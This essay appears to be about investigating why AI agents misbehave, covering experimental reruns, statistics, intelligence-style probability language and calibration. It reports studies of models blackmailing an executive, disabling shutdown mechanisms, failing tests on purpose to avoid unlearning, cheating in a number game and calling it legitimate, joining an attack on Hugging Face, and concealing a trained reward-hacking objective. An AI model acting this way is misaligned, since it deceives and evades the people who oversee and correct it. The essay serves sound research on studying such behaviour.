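The model's explanations did not reliably show the size of each effect. When it had to justify its edits, it cited protecting investors in nearly every run and ethical concerns in 84 per cent, although the ethical content had the larger effect. When it had to rank its motives, it put human rights first. An agent asked for reasons may list every reason that sounds respectable, so a forced ranking is probably more informative than an open question.

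### Blackmail, shutdown and deliberate failure

Interventions have also changed how researchers understand some well-known examples of alarming behaviour. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes an experiment in which Claude controlled a fictional company's email account. Claude learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m., and it tried to blackmail him, which looks like self-preservation.

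Hopman and colleagues later studied a blackmail scenario whose prompt instructed the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, removing that instruction cut Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate from 86 to 18 per cent. The essay also cites work by Macar and colleagues, who found that sentences about self-preservation in the model's reasoning had a negligible effect on whether it blackmailed anyone.

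The fall to 18 per cent shows that the instruction was a major cause. But the instruction may have worked by prompting a wish to survive, so the fall doesn't rule out that motive in the runs that included it. The blackmail in the runs without the instruction also still needs an explanation. The finding about the model's reasoning is better evidence against self-preservation, though a motive the model didn't write down wouldn't show up there.

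The evidence is clearer for the models that disabled a shutdown mechanism in an experiment by Palisade Research. They were apparently confused about whether finishing their maths problems took priority over allowing shutdown. In a companion post on designing test scenarios, Gerson and Aditya report that the models stopped resisting once the instructions gave shutdown priority, even when they learned that they would be wiped and replaced. A model that wanted to survive should have resisted more after learning this. If these models did want to survive, that desire was weaker than their tendency to follow a clear instruction.

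Aditya and Gerson found similar confusion when models failed a test on purpose. DeepSeek R1 took an arithmetic test after reading that the developers would make any model that scored above 50 per cent unlearn what it knew instead of deploying it. R1 scored 50 per cent or less in 60.5 per cent of runs. In its reasoning, R1 often treated the rule as a request to do badly, partly because it had also read that the developers wanted to see whether it could be deployed.

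The researchers removed that phrase and rewrote the file in two ways. One version marked the rule as meant for developers only. The other moved it to a list of past changes, with a note that it still applied but models were not supposed to see it. R1's rate of deliberate failure fell to about 6 per cent in one version and 4.2 per cent in the other. Under similar changes, the rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 31.6 per cent to zero.

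### How many runs are enough

Each of these rates is estimated from a limited number of runs. The table gives five results for which Aditya and Gerson report exact counts. Two come from a game in which the model must find a secret number using hints that are often wrong, but can cheat by opening the file that contains the number. The last column gives the range of true rates compatible with each count at 95 per cent confidence, using the Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions.

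| Result | Count | Rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 concealed tampering that was done for fun | 1 of 86 | 1% | 0.2–6% |
| R1 scored 50% or less when a low score would count against it | 5 of 432 | 1% | 0.5–3% |
| R1 scored 50% or less after one added sentence asked for its best work | 50 of 143 | 35% | 28–43% |
| Kimi K2.5 cheated in the number game | 6 of 99 | 6% | 3–13% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking called its own cheating legitimate | 16 of 20 | 80% | 58–92% |

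The essay doesn't give the number of runs behind its figures for Kimi's shortcuts or for the blackmail. If the 13 per cent for shortcuts came from 100 runs, the true rate could be from 8 to 21 per cent. With 1,000 runs, the range would narrow to 11 to 15 per cent. The fall in blackmail is so large that the exact number of runs hardly matters. Even with only 50 runs of each version, the ranges would be 74 to 93 per cent and 10 to 31 per cent, which are far apart.

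The number of runs an investigator needs depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the rate of a behaviour from 65 to 35 per cent, the investigator needs about 40 runs of each version. Detecting a fall from 13 to 6.5 per cent takes about 320 of each. Studying a rare behaviour can therefore require hundreds of runs per question, and a long agent run may take hours and cost a good deal of money.

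A claim that a behaviour vanished should also come with a range for its true rate. If a behaviour appears in none of 100 runs, its true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, which would mean thousands of cases in 100,000 uses. These ranges account only for chance variation between runs. In many of these experiments another AI model judged what the agent had done, and its errors would add to the uncertainty.

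### Twelve factors in 23 models

A case study can explain one behaviour in one scenario, but it can't show which causes are common. To look for common causes, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, studied unsanctioned behaviour, meaning actions that break norms or go against what people in the scenario want, such as deleting messages that propose restricting the AI. They built 11 scenarios in which they could switch 12 factors on or off independently, and tested 23 models.

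Six of the factors were strategic, meaning they should matter to an agent pursuing its own goals. They included a threat to the model's continued operation, monitoring by humans, and a conflict between the model's goals and those of its operators. The other six, such as the date of the scenario or an explicit instruction not to do anything that people would disapprove of, were non-strategic.

The researchers ran more than 600,000 tests, setting the factors at random each time. This is efficient because every test provides evidence about all 12 factors. If they spread the tests evenly, each model did about 2,400 in each scenario, with any given factor switched on in half of them. That is enough to measure the effect of one factor to within about four percentage points. They also guarded against circular analysis, which is finding a pattern in some data and then using the same data to confirm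 it.

Strategic and non-strategic factors explained about equal shares of the changes in behaviour. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary of the work, puts the strategic share at 30 to 70 per cent for many of the models. The most influential strategic factors were goal conflict and goal instructions, which gave the model an explicit aim such as "global coordination". Each multiplied the odds of unsanctioned behaviour by roughly 1.5. That would raise a rate of 2 per cent to about 3 per cent, or a rate of 50 per cent to 60 per cent.

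The most influential non-strategic factors were the instruction to avoid actions people would disapprove of and instructions on whether to act independently or consult humans. More capable models were not more strategic overall, though some evidence suggested that they responded more to goal conflict.

UK AISI thinks the results suggest that earlier examples of bad behaviour were partly genuine misalignment, because models act to some extent as if they had goals that conflict with their users'. The equal split is weak support for this, since UK AISI acknowledges that a different choice of factors might have given a different split. The label "strategic" is also debatable, because a model that breaks a rule to serve an aim from its prompt may be following one instruction too eagerly rather than pursuing a goal of its own.

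UK AISI also warns that finding an effect doesn't show why it occurs. Under goal conflict, a model might delete messages to win the conflict, or because the conflict draws its attention to the chance to delete them. For someone investigating a single incident, the experiment is probably most useful as a source of things to vary, starting with the instructions and any conflict over goals.

### How an intervention can mislead

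A strong motive can mask the effect of a weaker one. When Aditya and Gerson moved the company in the email scenario from Myanmar to Sweden, disclosures fell only from 65 to 59 per cent. After they removed the ethical and legal triggers and a line suggesting that the company had misled investors, the same move cut disclosures from 19 to 3 per cent. They conclude that stronger motives had masked the effect of the country.

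A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose ethical concern would lead a model to disclose in 50 per cent of runs, and concern for investors would separately do so in 30 per cent. Together they produce disclosure in

1 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65

or 65 per cent of runs. Removing the concern for investors lowers the rate by only 15 points, although that concern alone would produce 30 per cent. An investigator who tests one factor at a time will therefore tend to underrate all of them.

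But a small sample can also produce a result that looks like masking. With 100 runs of each version, a measured fall of 6 points is consistent with anything from a 7-point rise to a 19-point fall, so the country might have had the same 16-point effect from the beginning. Investigators who suspect an interaction need enough runs to compare the two effects with each other, as well as each effect with zero.

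An intervention may also fail to remove the factor it targets. To clear up R1's confusion in the arithmetic test, the researchers first added a sentence saying that they wanted an accurate picture of its maximum ability. R1 still failed on purpose in 35 per cent of runs. An investigator who stopped there might have blamed self-preservation for the remaining failures. Aditya and Gerson read R1's reasoning and found that it acknowledged the new sentence but then gave priority to the rule about deployment.

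Confusion is a plausible explanation, but in the quoted passage R1 writes that it must avoid doing too well "to be deployed". That could reflect a misunderstanding of what the developers wanted or a goal of being deployed. The more successful changes don't settle this, because they both clarified the rule and made it less prominent. A model with the goal of being deployed might have paid less attention to a rule placed in a list of past changes. Confusion is still more likely, since R1's reasoning is full of it, but the fall from 60.5 to 4.2 per cent is weaker evidence for it than it looks.

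Investigators can check whether a change had its intended effect by looking for the supposed motive in the model's later reasoning. When the product in the email scenario tracked vehicles, human rights no longer appeared in the model's stated reasons, but ethical concerns still appeared in 26 per cent of them. Some of the remaining 35 per cent of disclosures may therefore have had an ethical motive too.

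Sometimes a change that removes one cause of a behaviour introduces another. In the number game, Kimi K2 Thinking cheated in 76.8 per cent of runs when the prompt presented the game as a serious assessment, and in 56.5 per cent when it presented it as a casual game. The casual version removed the pressure of being assessed, but it also made the model more likely to treat the game as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which encourages cheating. The effect of removing the pressure may therefore have been larger than 20 points.

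Side effects can also make a model look more innocent than it is. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a task in which Kimi K2 Thinking had to improve a prompt for solving maths problems, and often wrote the answers to the practice problems into the prompt. When the researchers made the model state after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this, it stopped. The essay concludes that the model had shown poor judgement. But the question also revealed what the researchers were worried about and suggested that they were watching. A model that had been cheating knowingly might have stopped for that reason.

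Recognising a test can make a model behave better or worse. The essay cites Lindner and colleagues, who found that Gemini models sometimes recognised which bad action a test was looking for and took it on purpose. Aditya and Gerson distinguish a model that notices an artificial setting from one that works out what the test measures, because only the second can deliberately change the result. In the email scenario, Kimi K2.5 mentioned a possible test in fewer than 10 per cent of runs, and it behaved almost the same way in those runs as in the others. This is reassuring, but it covers only suspicions that the model wrote down.

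Failed predictions are the hardest results to interpret. Kimi K2 Thinking did not try to steer reviewers away from its shortcuts, which may mean that it had nothing to hide. It may also have found the test confusing, recognised it as a test, or been willing to take a shortcut but not to cover it up. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the test could not have revealed concealment in any run. Then even a model with something to hide has at least a 30 per cent chance of passing every run, so passing favours innocence by a likelihood ratio of at most 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3, however many times the test is repeated.

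The essay advises investigators to blame the experiment first when a prediction fails, and to change their minds very little. Applied too freely, this advice would protect any hypothesis from being disproved. But the essay gives failed predictions more weight when there is a positive control, a case in which the test ought to succeed. Investigators could, for example, instruct Kimi to hide its shortcut and count how often it picks the narrow review. If it does so in 95 of 100 runs, the test was clear enough, and the original result becomes much better evidence. They should run the control before they know whether the prediction has failed, so that they aren't tempted to look for faults only in tests whose results they dislike.

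### When nobody can repeat the incident

Re-running an agent depends on recreating its situation. Investigators can't let an agent attack Hugging Face again, so they have to replace the real target with a copy. The essay suggests that language models could imitate the outside services an agent used. This works badly for finding out what the agent believed about its surroundings. In Anthropic's incidents, for example, the dispute was over whether the models thought the internet was simulated, and a simulated internet would make that belief true.

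Groups of agents are even harder to re-run. An investigator could replay one Hugging Face agent with the other agents' original messages, but once it did something new, those messages would no longer match the replies it would have received.

If an agent does something once in 1,000 runs, an investigator needs about 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Starting the runs from a later point in the transcript helps, as Anthropic did when it resampled its own incidents. For a long run, the essay suggests repeatedly halving the transcript to find the turn at which the behaviour became likely.

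Restarting an agent partway through a run gives a narrower measurement, though. Kimi K2.5 cheated in six of 99 complete runs of the number game. When Aditya and Gerson restarted it after the first paragraph of reasoning from one of those six, it cheated in 25 of 29. The second rate measures how often the model cheats after that opening paragraph, and is weak evidence of how often it would cheat from the beginning.

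Sometimes the model itself is unavailable, as with the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Investigators might try a close relative, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the other 5 per cent of the agents. Testing a relative can show that an explanation is possible, but the relative may show the behaviour at a very different rate. In the number game, Kimi K2 Thinking cheated in 76.8 per cent of runs and the newer Kimi K2.5 in 6 per cent. Developers also train later models to stop behaviour that has caused concern. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on its original blackmail tests, so testing a current Claude model may do little to explain why Opus 4.1 resorted to blackmail.

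Investigators who can't run the model can still compare the runs they have. Some Hugging Face agents had impossible tasks and others did not, and some read a particular message before others did. If impossible tasks drove the attack, agents with possible ones should have joined later or less often. But the messages were not assigned at random. An agent that went looking for advice on cheating was more likely to read a message about Hugging Face, and probably more likely to join the attack even without reading it.

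The tasks are a better basis for comparison if OpenAI assigned them without regard to how an agent was likely to behave. Even then, the comparison should include every agent that received a task. The available transcripts come almost entirely from agents that used the message board, and agents with impossible tasks had more reason to use it.

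## Stating probability and confidence in words

Most investigators use words to say how likely each explanation of an agent's goal is, and readers often take those words to mean a higher or lower probability than the investigator intended.

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies issued an estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped run the office behind the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him a few days later what odds this meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was surprised, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds.

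Kent then asked the other members of the board what probability they had in mind when they agreed on the wording. Each gave a different figure, ranging from 20 to 80 per cent, so they had agreed on a sentence without noticing that they disagreed about how likely the attack was. Those two figures are odds of 1:4 and 4:1, and an investigator would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 16 to move from the lower to the higher.

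Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to give such phrases fixed meanings. They first attached odds to 11 phrases, but decided that intelligence was rarely good enough to justify distinctions that fine. Their second chart had five phrases: "almost certain" (about 93 per cent), "probable" (75), "chances about even" (50), "probably not" (30) and "almost certainly not" (7), with margins of 5 to 12 percentage points either way.

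They kept "possible" for events that might happen but whose odds nobody could estimate, and they banned adjectives in front of it, as in "serious possibility", which implies high odds without giving any. Kent also disliked "appears" and "suggests", because a writer can use them without admitting to a judgement or explaining its basis.

Colleagues whom Kent called the "poets" thought this gave language a false precision, and the chart never became official. Kent did agree with them that many readers don't pay close attention to words for probability, so a writer who chooses them carefully may still be misunderstood.

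### The American and British scales

Both countries now have official scales. The American one is in Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies. The British one, called the Probability Yardstick, is in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

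| American terms | Range | British terms | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
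| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The American bands touch, so two analysts who put the same judgement at 79 and 81 per cent will use different words for nearly the same opinion. The British bands are separated by gaps of about five points, which keep neighbouring terms distinct. But the six gaps cover about 30 of the 100 points, and an analyst whose estimate falls in a gap has to move it up or down. The British scale also has no term for exactly 50 per cent.

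American and British terms can make the same estimate sound quite different. If investigators think there is a 42 per cent chance that an agent was trying to escape monitoring, the American term is "unlikely" and the British term is "realistic possibility". Readers may dismiss the idea if they see the American term but plan for it if they see the British one.

Even a correctly chosen term can mislead. Kent worried about possibilities with a 30 per cent chance of being true, which can matter a great deal even though "unlikely" makes them sound negligible. For example, a 30 per cent chance that an agent deliberately disabled its monitoring is "unlikely" on both scales, but it would justify expensive precautions.

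These scales suit judgements about motive because analysts use them for past events as well as forecasts. The UK government describes the probability of an explanation as the chance that it is correct.

### What confidence adds to a probability

Analytic confidence describes the basis for a probability. Under ODNI's directive, it may depend on the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic of the argument and the analysts' understanding of the topic. The directive doesn't define high, moderate and low confidence, and American agencies have used different criteria for them.

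The UK government has analysts rate confidence under three headings: the information they have, how rigorously they have analysed it, and how complex and fast-changing the subject is. Analysts also explain where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, what would reduce it.

For an investigation of an AI agent, the information would include the transcripts and any outside records. Rigour would depend partly on whether anyone had re-run the agent to test rival explanations. Complexity would be high if the agent had worked with hundreds of other agents.

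A judgement can be probable but poorly supported, like the earlier one that the coding agent was likely to have been reducing delay, which rested on half a log. It can also be evenly balanced but well supported:

*There is a roughly even chance that the agent will delete the module if it gets the same job again. Our confidence in this judgement is high, because it did so in 503 of 1,000 reruns.*

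This example is about what the agent will do, since high confidence in even odds should be rare when the question is about motive. Investigators would need to have seen nearly all the evidence they could hope for and found that it still favoured neither explanation.

One way to make confidence more precise is to ask how far new evidence might move the probability. Suppose two investigators both put the chance that the agent wanted speed at 70 per cent. The first has a complete log and hundreds of reruns, and expects any further evidence to move this by only a few points. The second lacks half the log, and thinks that recovering it would either raise the probability to 95 per cent or lower it to 20. The possible results have to average out to the present figure, so the higher one must have a two-in-three chance:

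⅔ × 95 + ⅓ × 20 = 70

Both investigators would write "likely". The second has much more reason to delay an expensive decision until somebody has looked for the missing half.

The same arithmetic shows why "almost certain" fits badly with low confidence. If a judgement has a probability of 97 per cent, the chance that new evidence will lower it to 20 per cent is at most 4 per cent. An investigator who thinks the missing half of a log could easily overturn a conclusion should not call it almost certain, because weak evidence should have left the probability close to where it started.

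ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because the two are easy to mix up. Someone who reads "we have low confidence that the agent was probably evading its monitors" might easily conclude that it probably wasn't. Senior readers had complained about confusing statements, and in 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, told analysts writing for the President's daily briefing to keep the two apart. The current directive made this a general rule.

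### How readers interpret the words

Kent's experience was not unusual. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, published alongside Kent's article, reports a survey that found general agreement about "probable" and a few equivalents but much disagreement about other terms. Heuer's book describes a test in which 23 NATO officers who were used to reading intelligence reports read sentences that were identical except for the term of probability, and gave a percentage for each. They broadly agreed on "better than even" and differed widely on most of the other terms.

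An official scale of probability terms helps only if readers know the range each term stands for. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested several ways of telling them, in an online experiment with 924 people and the terms from Directive 203. When participants saw the words alone, on average 32 per cent of their interpretations matched the official ranges. When each term had its range in brackets after it, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)", 66 per cent did. Putting the ranges in a separate table that readers could open, or in a note that appeared when they hovered over the word, made little difference.

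The experiment supports printing the numeric range beside a probability word every time the word is used, since a glossary at the back of a report will probably do little. But about a third of the interpretations were still wrong when the right range was on the screen. Some participants may have been giving their own opinion of how likely the event was instead of what the writer meant.

Readers also tend to take probability terms to mean something closer to 50 per cent than the writer intended. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, found this when they tested sentences from the United Nations climate panel's reports on people in 24 countries. Adding numerical ranges reduced the difference. If people read incident reports the same way, they will underrate an investigator's strongest findings and take remote possibilities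 too seriously.

*Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence* (Irwin and Mandel, 2023) reports two experiments with about 1,100 people in total, including 41 intelligence analysts. Participants confused confidence with probability, and the analysts did so despite their professional background, so a rule that the two must be stated in separate sentences is unlikely to be enough. Most participants found numbers more informative than words, although the analysts were about evenly divided on which they preferred.

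Confidence is hard to state in words partly because the term covers several things. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2018) separates it into the reliability of the evidence, the range of opinion that reasonable people might hold, and how much the judgement could change with new information. In one of the paper's experiments, each had a separate effect on how national security professionals judged a decision. An investigator could therefore replace "moderate confidence" with three statements, for example that the log is complete, that two reviewers put the probability at 60 and 75 per cent, and that reruns planned for next week could change those estimates substantially.

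### What a band leaves out

The UK government prefers words because numbers can make a judgement look more precise than it is, and few intelligence judgements rest on quantitative data. Kent gave up on using 11 categories for much the same reason. Evidence can partly settle whether words are precise enough. If analysts can't tell a 60 per cent chance from a 75 per cent one, calling both "likely" loses nothing.

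*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) compares the accuracy of 888,328 forecasts from a tournament about world politics with that of rounded versions of the same forecasts. The rounded versions used coarser values that matched common verbal scales, including the one recommended to American analysts. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, and the loss was not confined to extreme probabilities or near-term events.

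A simple calculation shows where rounding costs most. A common penalty for a forecast is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance is p and the forecaster states q, the average penalty is

p × (1 − p) + (p − q)²

Nobody can avoid the first part, which comes from chance. The second part comes from stating the wrong number. The table assumes the reader takes each American term to mean the middle of its band.

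| True chance | Term | Middle of the band | Unavoidable penalty | Added by rounding | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | Likely | 67.5% | 0.246 | 0.013 | 5% |
| 94% | Very likely | 87.5% | 0.056 | 0.004 | 7% |
| 0.1% | Remote | 3% | 0.0010 | 0.0008 | 84% |

For most judgements the loss is small, and much smaller than when a reader misunderstands the word. The last row is an exception because the American scale starts at 1 per cent and has no proper term for a chance of one in a thousand. The nearest is "remote". This matters for AI agents because companies run them so often. Over 100,000 runs, a behaviour with a 0.1 per cent chance would occur about 100 times, and one with a 3 per cent chance about 3,000 times. Investigators who have counted a behaviour in reruns should give the count.

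A band can also be too wide for the decision a reader has to make. If a company will withdraw an agent once the chance of deliberate evasion passes 65 per cent, it can't tell from "likely" whether the chance has passed that threshold.

A former analyst writing in The Cipher Brief proposes replacing the seven American probability bands with four, arguing that analysts would find four easier to use, use them more often and be more accurate. The tournament results are evidence against the accuracy claim, at least for people who can make finer distinctions. But those forecasters had questions with clear answers and learned whether they had been right. People who judge an agent's motives seldom find out, so it is less certain that their finer distinctions are meaningful.

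### A disputed judgement about Russia's aims

The best-known recent dispute over a confidence level was also about intent. In December 2016 President Obama ordered an assessment of Russian interference in that year's American election. The CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) jointly wrote the public version, *Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections*, which ODNI published on 6 January 2017.

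US intelligence agencies had high confidence that President Putin had ordered a campaign to undermine faith in American democracy and to damage Hillary Clinton. Mother Jones recounts that they also assessed that Putin and the Russian government "aspired to help President-elect Trump's election chances". The CIA and FBI had high confidence in this second judgement, and the NSA had moderate confidence.

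The sentence about helping Trump gives no probability. All three agencies agreed with the judgement, and the NSA may have thought it just as likely as the others did but considered the evidence weaker. A reader who takes "high confidence" to mean 90 per cent and "moderate confidence" to mean 60 per cent will infer a disagreement about Russia that may not have existed.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reviewed the assessment in the fourth volume of *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, published in April 2020. The bipartisan committee interviewed or heard from more than 40 intelligence officers. It called the differing confidence levels "justified and properly represented", and found that both sides had reasonable grounds and had argued openly. It reported no significant flaws in the analysis, though the analysts did not do a formal analysis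 of competing hypotheses, partly because of the short deadline.

Five years later, the CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) concluded that the judgement about helping Trump "did not merit" the high confidence the CIA had given it, and that the NSA's moderate rating was closer to the standards in Directive 203. The agency's analysts carried out the review on the orders of John Ratcliffe, President Trump's CIA director.

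Its main reason was the number of sources. According to an annex to the 2016 assessment, high confidence generally means that a judgement rests on "high-quality information from multiple sources", while moderate confidence means that the information is credible and plausible but not sufficiently corroborated. Several good sources supported the aims of undermining democracy and harming Clinton. For the aim of helping Trump, the assessment emphasised one highly classified CIA report. The reviewers accepted that this report was credible and that the assessment's reading of it was the most natural one. But the report's key clause was ambiguous, and a senior CIA officer remarked that "five people read it five ways".

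The Senate committee had counted more kinds of evidence, citing public remarks by Russian leaders and coverage in Russian state media as well as secret reporting. The CIA's reviewers also knew about this material but treated the conclusion drawn from it as an inference. Most analysts had reasoned that in a two-person race, hurting Clinton meant helping Trump.

That sensibly describes the effect, but it is weaker evidence of the aim. Russia might have attacked Clinton because it wanted Trump to win, or because it expected Clinton to win and wanted a weakened president. The attacks are about equally probable under either explanation, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1. Evidence that Russian leaders cared who won would separate the two. The CIA's reviewers found that the authors had left out a small body of credible reporting suggesting that Putin was more ambivalent. The reviewers thought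 the authors could have included it and still reached the same conclusion.

The two reviews also differ on how the assessment used the Steele dossier, a set of unverified reports about Trump and Russia that the FBI wanted included. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the assessment summarised the dossier in an annex and did not use it to support any judgement. The CIA's reviewers agreed that the summary was in an annex, with a disclaimer, but pointed out that the main text of the most highly classified version referred to this material in the fourth supporting point under the judgement about helping Trump. Readers could therefore have taken it for evidence.

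The reviews also disagree about how freely the analysts worked. The Senate's witnesses consistently denied any political pressure to reach particular conclusions. The CIA's reviewers reported the same denial from the drafters but thought the process had discouraged debate. The main authors had less than a week to write the draft and less than two days to coordinate it with other agencies. Before the only coordination meeting, the CIA's director, John Brennan, told staff that the agency heads already had a "strong consensus" on Russia's intent.

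Both reviews have limits. Much of the Senate's discussion of the confidence levels remains secret, so the public can't check its reasoning. The CIA's reviewers used only CIA material that the agency had given to congressional investigators, and they worked for a director whose president had a strong interest in the answer. In *Retconning ‘Russiagate’*, DiResta (2025) accuses Ratcliffe of encouraging people to rewrite history. But the CIA's reviewers called the overall assessment defensible, praised much of its analysis and did not say that the judgement about helping Trump was false.

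On the confidence level, the CIA's reviewers have the better argument, because they compared the evidence with the written definition. The Senate committee asked mainly whether each agency's position was reasonable, and a position can be reasonable without meeting the definition of "high". A clearer version might have said that Russia very likely wanted to help Trump, and then, in a separate sentence, that confidence was moderate because the judgement depended mainly on one ambiguous report. ("Very likely" is only an illustration here, since the agencies published no probability.)

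The first draft combined all three Russian aims in one finding. The authors separated the aim of helping Trump after the NSA and others objected, and the CIA's reviewers thought it then "struggled to stand on its own". Investigators of AI agents can make the same mistake by combining an immediate aim with a further one. They may have hundreds of log entries showing that an agent wanted files from a server, but only one line of reasoning about why it wanted them. A single confidence level for both aims would make the evidence for the further one look much stronger than it is.

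## Testing whether investigators are calibrated

Nobody can look up what Putin wanted, so the two reviews of the CIA's "high confidence" can continue to disagree. But if an investigator has made a hundred judgements that were later checked against the truth, anyone can count how many of the "likely" ones were true and use that count to decide how far to trust the investigator's next "likely".

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

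Investigators are well calibrated if about 80 per cent of the judgements they put at 80 per cent are true, about 30 per cent of those they put at 30 per cent are true, and so on. They are overconfident if their probabilities are too close to 0 or 100 per cent, and underconfident if their probabilities are too close to 50 per cent. Discrimination is the separate skill of giving true statements higher probabilities than false ones. If 40 per cent of agents in a set of cases were evading their monitors, an investigator who says "40 per cent" every time is calibrated but does not distinguish the agents that were evading their monitors from those that were not.

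The Brier score measures both. It is the average, over many judgements, of the squared penalty used earlier to calculate the effect of rounding. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. In this invented example, an investigator judges whether each of five agents knew it was breaking its instructions, and then learns the answer.

| Case | Stated probability | Did the agent know? | Squared gap |
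|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.8 | Yes | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.7 | No | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.3 | No | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.1 | No | 0.01 |
| **Average** | | | **0.128** |

An investigator who said 40 per cent every time would have scored 0.24, so this one can tell the cases apart to some extent. Case 3 accounts for about three-quarters of the total penalty. If the investigator had put it at 95 per cent, the score would have risen to 0.21, and that one confident mistake would have cancelled most of the benefit of the four good judgements.

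Five cases are far too few to measure calibration. Even ten judgements made with 90 per cent confidence don't show much, because a perfectly calibrated investigator would get three or more of them wrong about one time in 14.

### Intelligence analysts' records

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts by Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa. The analysts had put a number on each forecast in internal versions of their reports between 2005 and 2011, and two outside experts coded what had happened. In 94 per cent of cases the forecast was on the right side of 50 per cent. The average Brier score was 0.074, which has three parts:

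0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074

The first part is the score the analysts would have received if they had given the overall frequency of events as their probability every time. The second is the improvement from discrimination, and the third is the loss from poor calibration.

Most of that small loss came from underconfidence. When Mandel and Barnes changed every 75 per cent to 90, every 90 to 100, and adjusted the lower values similarly, the typical gap between stated and actual frequencies fell from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. They chose the adjustment to suit these forecasts, so it would probably help less with new ones. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts and again found good calibration with some underconfidence. It found no evidence that the analysts did well because their topics were easy.

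Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found the opposite bias, overconfidence, in a survey of 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. The officials estimated the chances that statements were true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements to which they gave a 90 per cent chance were true only 57 per cent of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68 per cent of them would have done better by answering "50 per cent" to everything.

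The Canadian analysts wrote about regions they knew, and managers and often colleagues reviewed their forecasts. Friedman's officials instead answered 30 to 40 questions in one sitting, and he describes the results as a measure of intuition. An investigator who spends weeks on an agent's transcripts works more like the Canadian analysts, but seldom has years of experience with that agent.

Some of Friedman's officials first spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident. They scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better), and 91 per cent of the improvement came from greater caution. The same warning would probably have made the Canadian analysts less accurate, because they were already too cautious. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, criticise intelligence agencies for giving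 such warnings without checking which way their analysts err. Most agencies don't track their accuracy at all, according to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021). Investigators of AI agents should find out whether they are overconfident or too cautious before they try to correct for it.

Friedman also found that people are too ready to accept whatever statement they are judging. He asked some officials to estimate the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and others to estimate the chance of the reverse. The two average answers should add up to 100 per cent, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110. An investigator who considers only whether an agent was hiding from its monitors may overrate that possibility for the same reason. Dividing 100 per cent among all rival explanations should reduce the problem.

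### Why motives are harder to score than forecasts

About a quarter of the 3,881 judgements in the Canadian reports were explanations, such as the probable cause of a past event. The analysts gave numbers only to forecasts, so Mandel and Barnes left the explanations unscored. About 20 per cent of the numbered forecasts had outcomes too ambiguous to code as true or false.

Unlike most forecasts, a judgement about motive has no date by which somebody can check it. Human adversaries occasionally confess or leave papers behind, but an agent's later confession is weak evidence because models readily accept what a questioner suggests.

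MITRE quotes analysts who object even to scoring forecasts. One says that when a predicted event doesn't happen, no one can tell whether the forecast was accurate. That is true of a single forecast, but accuracy can be measured across several hundred. Another says that accuracy matters less than giving policymakers understanding and options. A report on an agent's motive can be useful even if it only identifies the right tests to run. But a company that has to choose between a cheap filter and expensive containment needs the report's stated probability to be roughly right.

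### Models with a hidden behaviour

Unlike intelligence agencies, AI developers can give a model a hidden goal or behaviour on purpose, and then see whether investigators find it.

In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the grading to score well in training) and to conceal this objective. Four human teams who did not know the objective then used tools to look for it in an auditing game. Three teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 30 to 95 per cent, and a team that has learned the objective can't play again.

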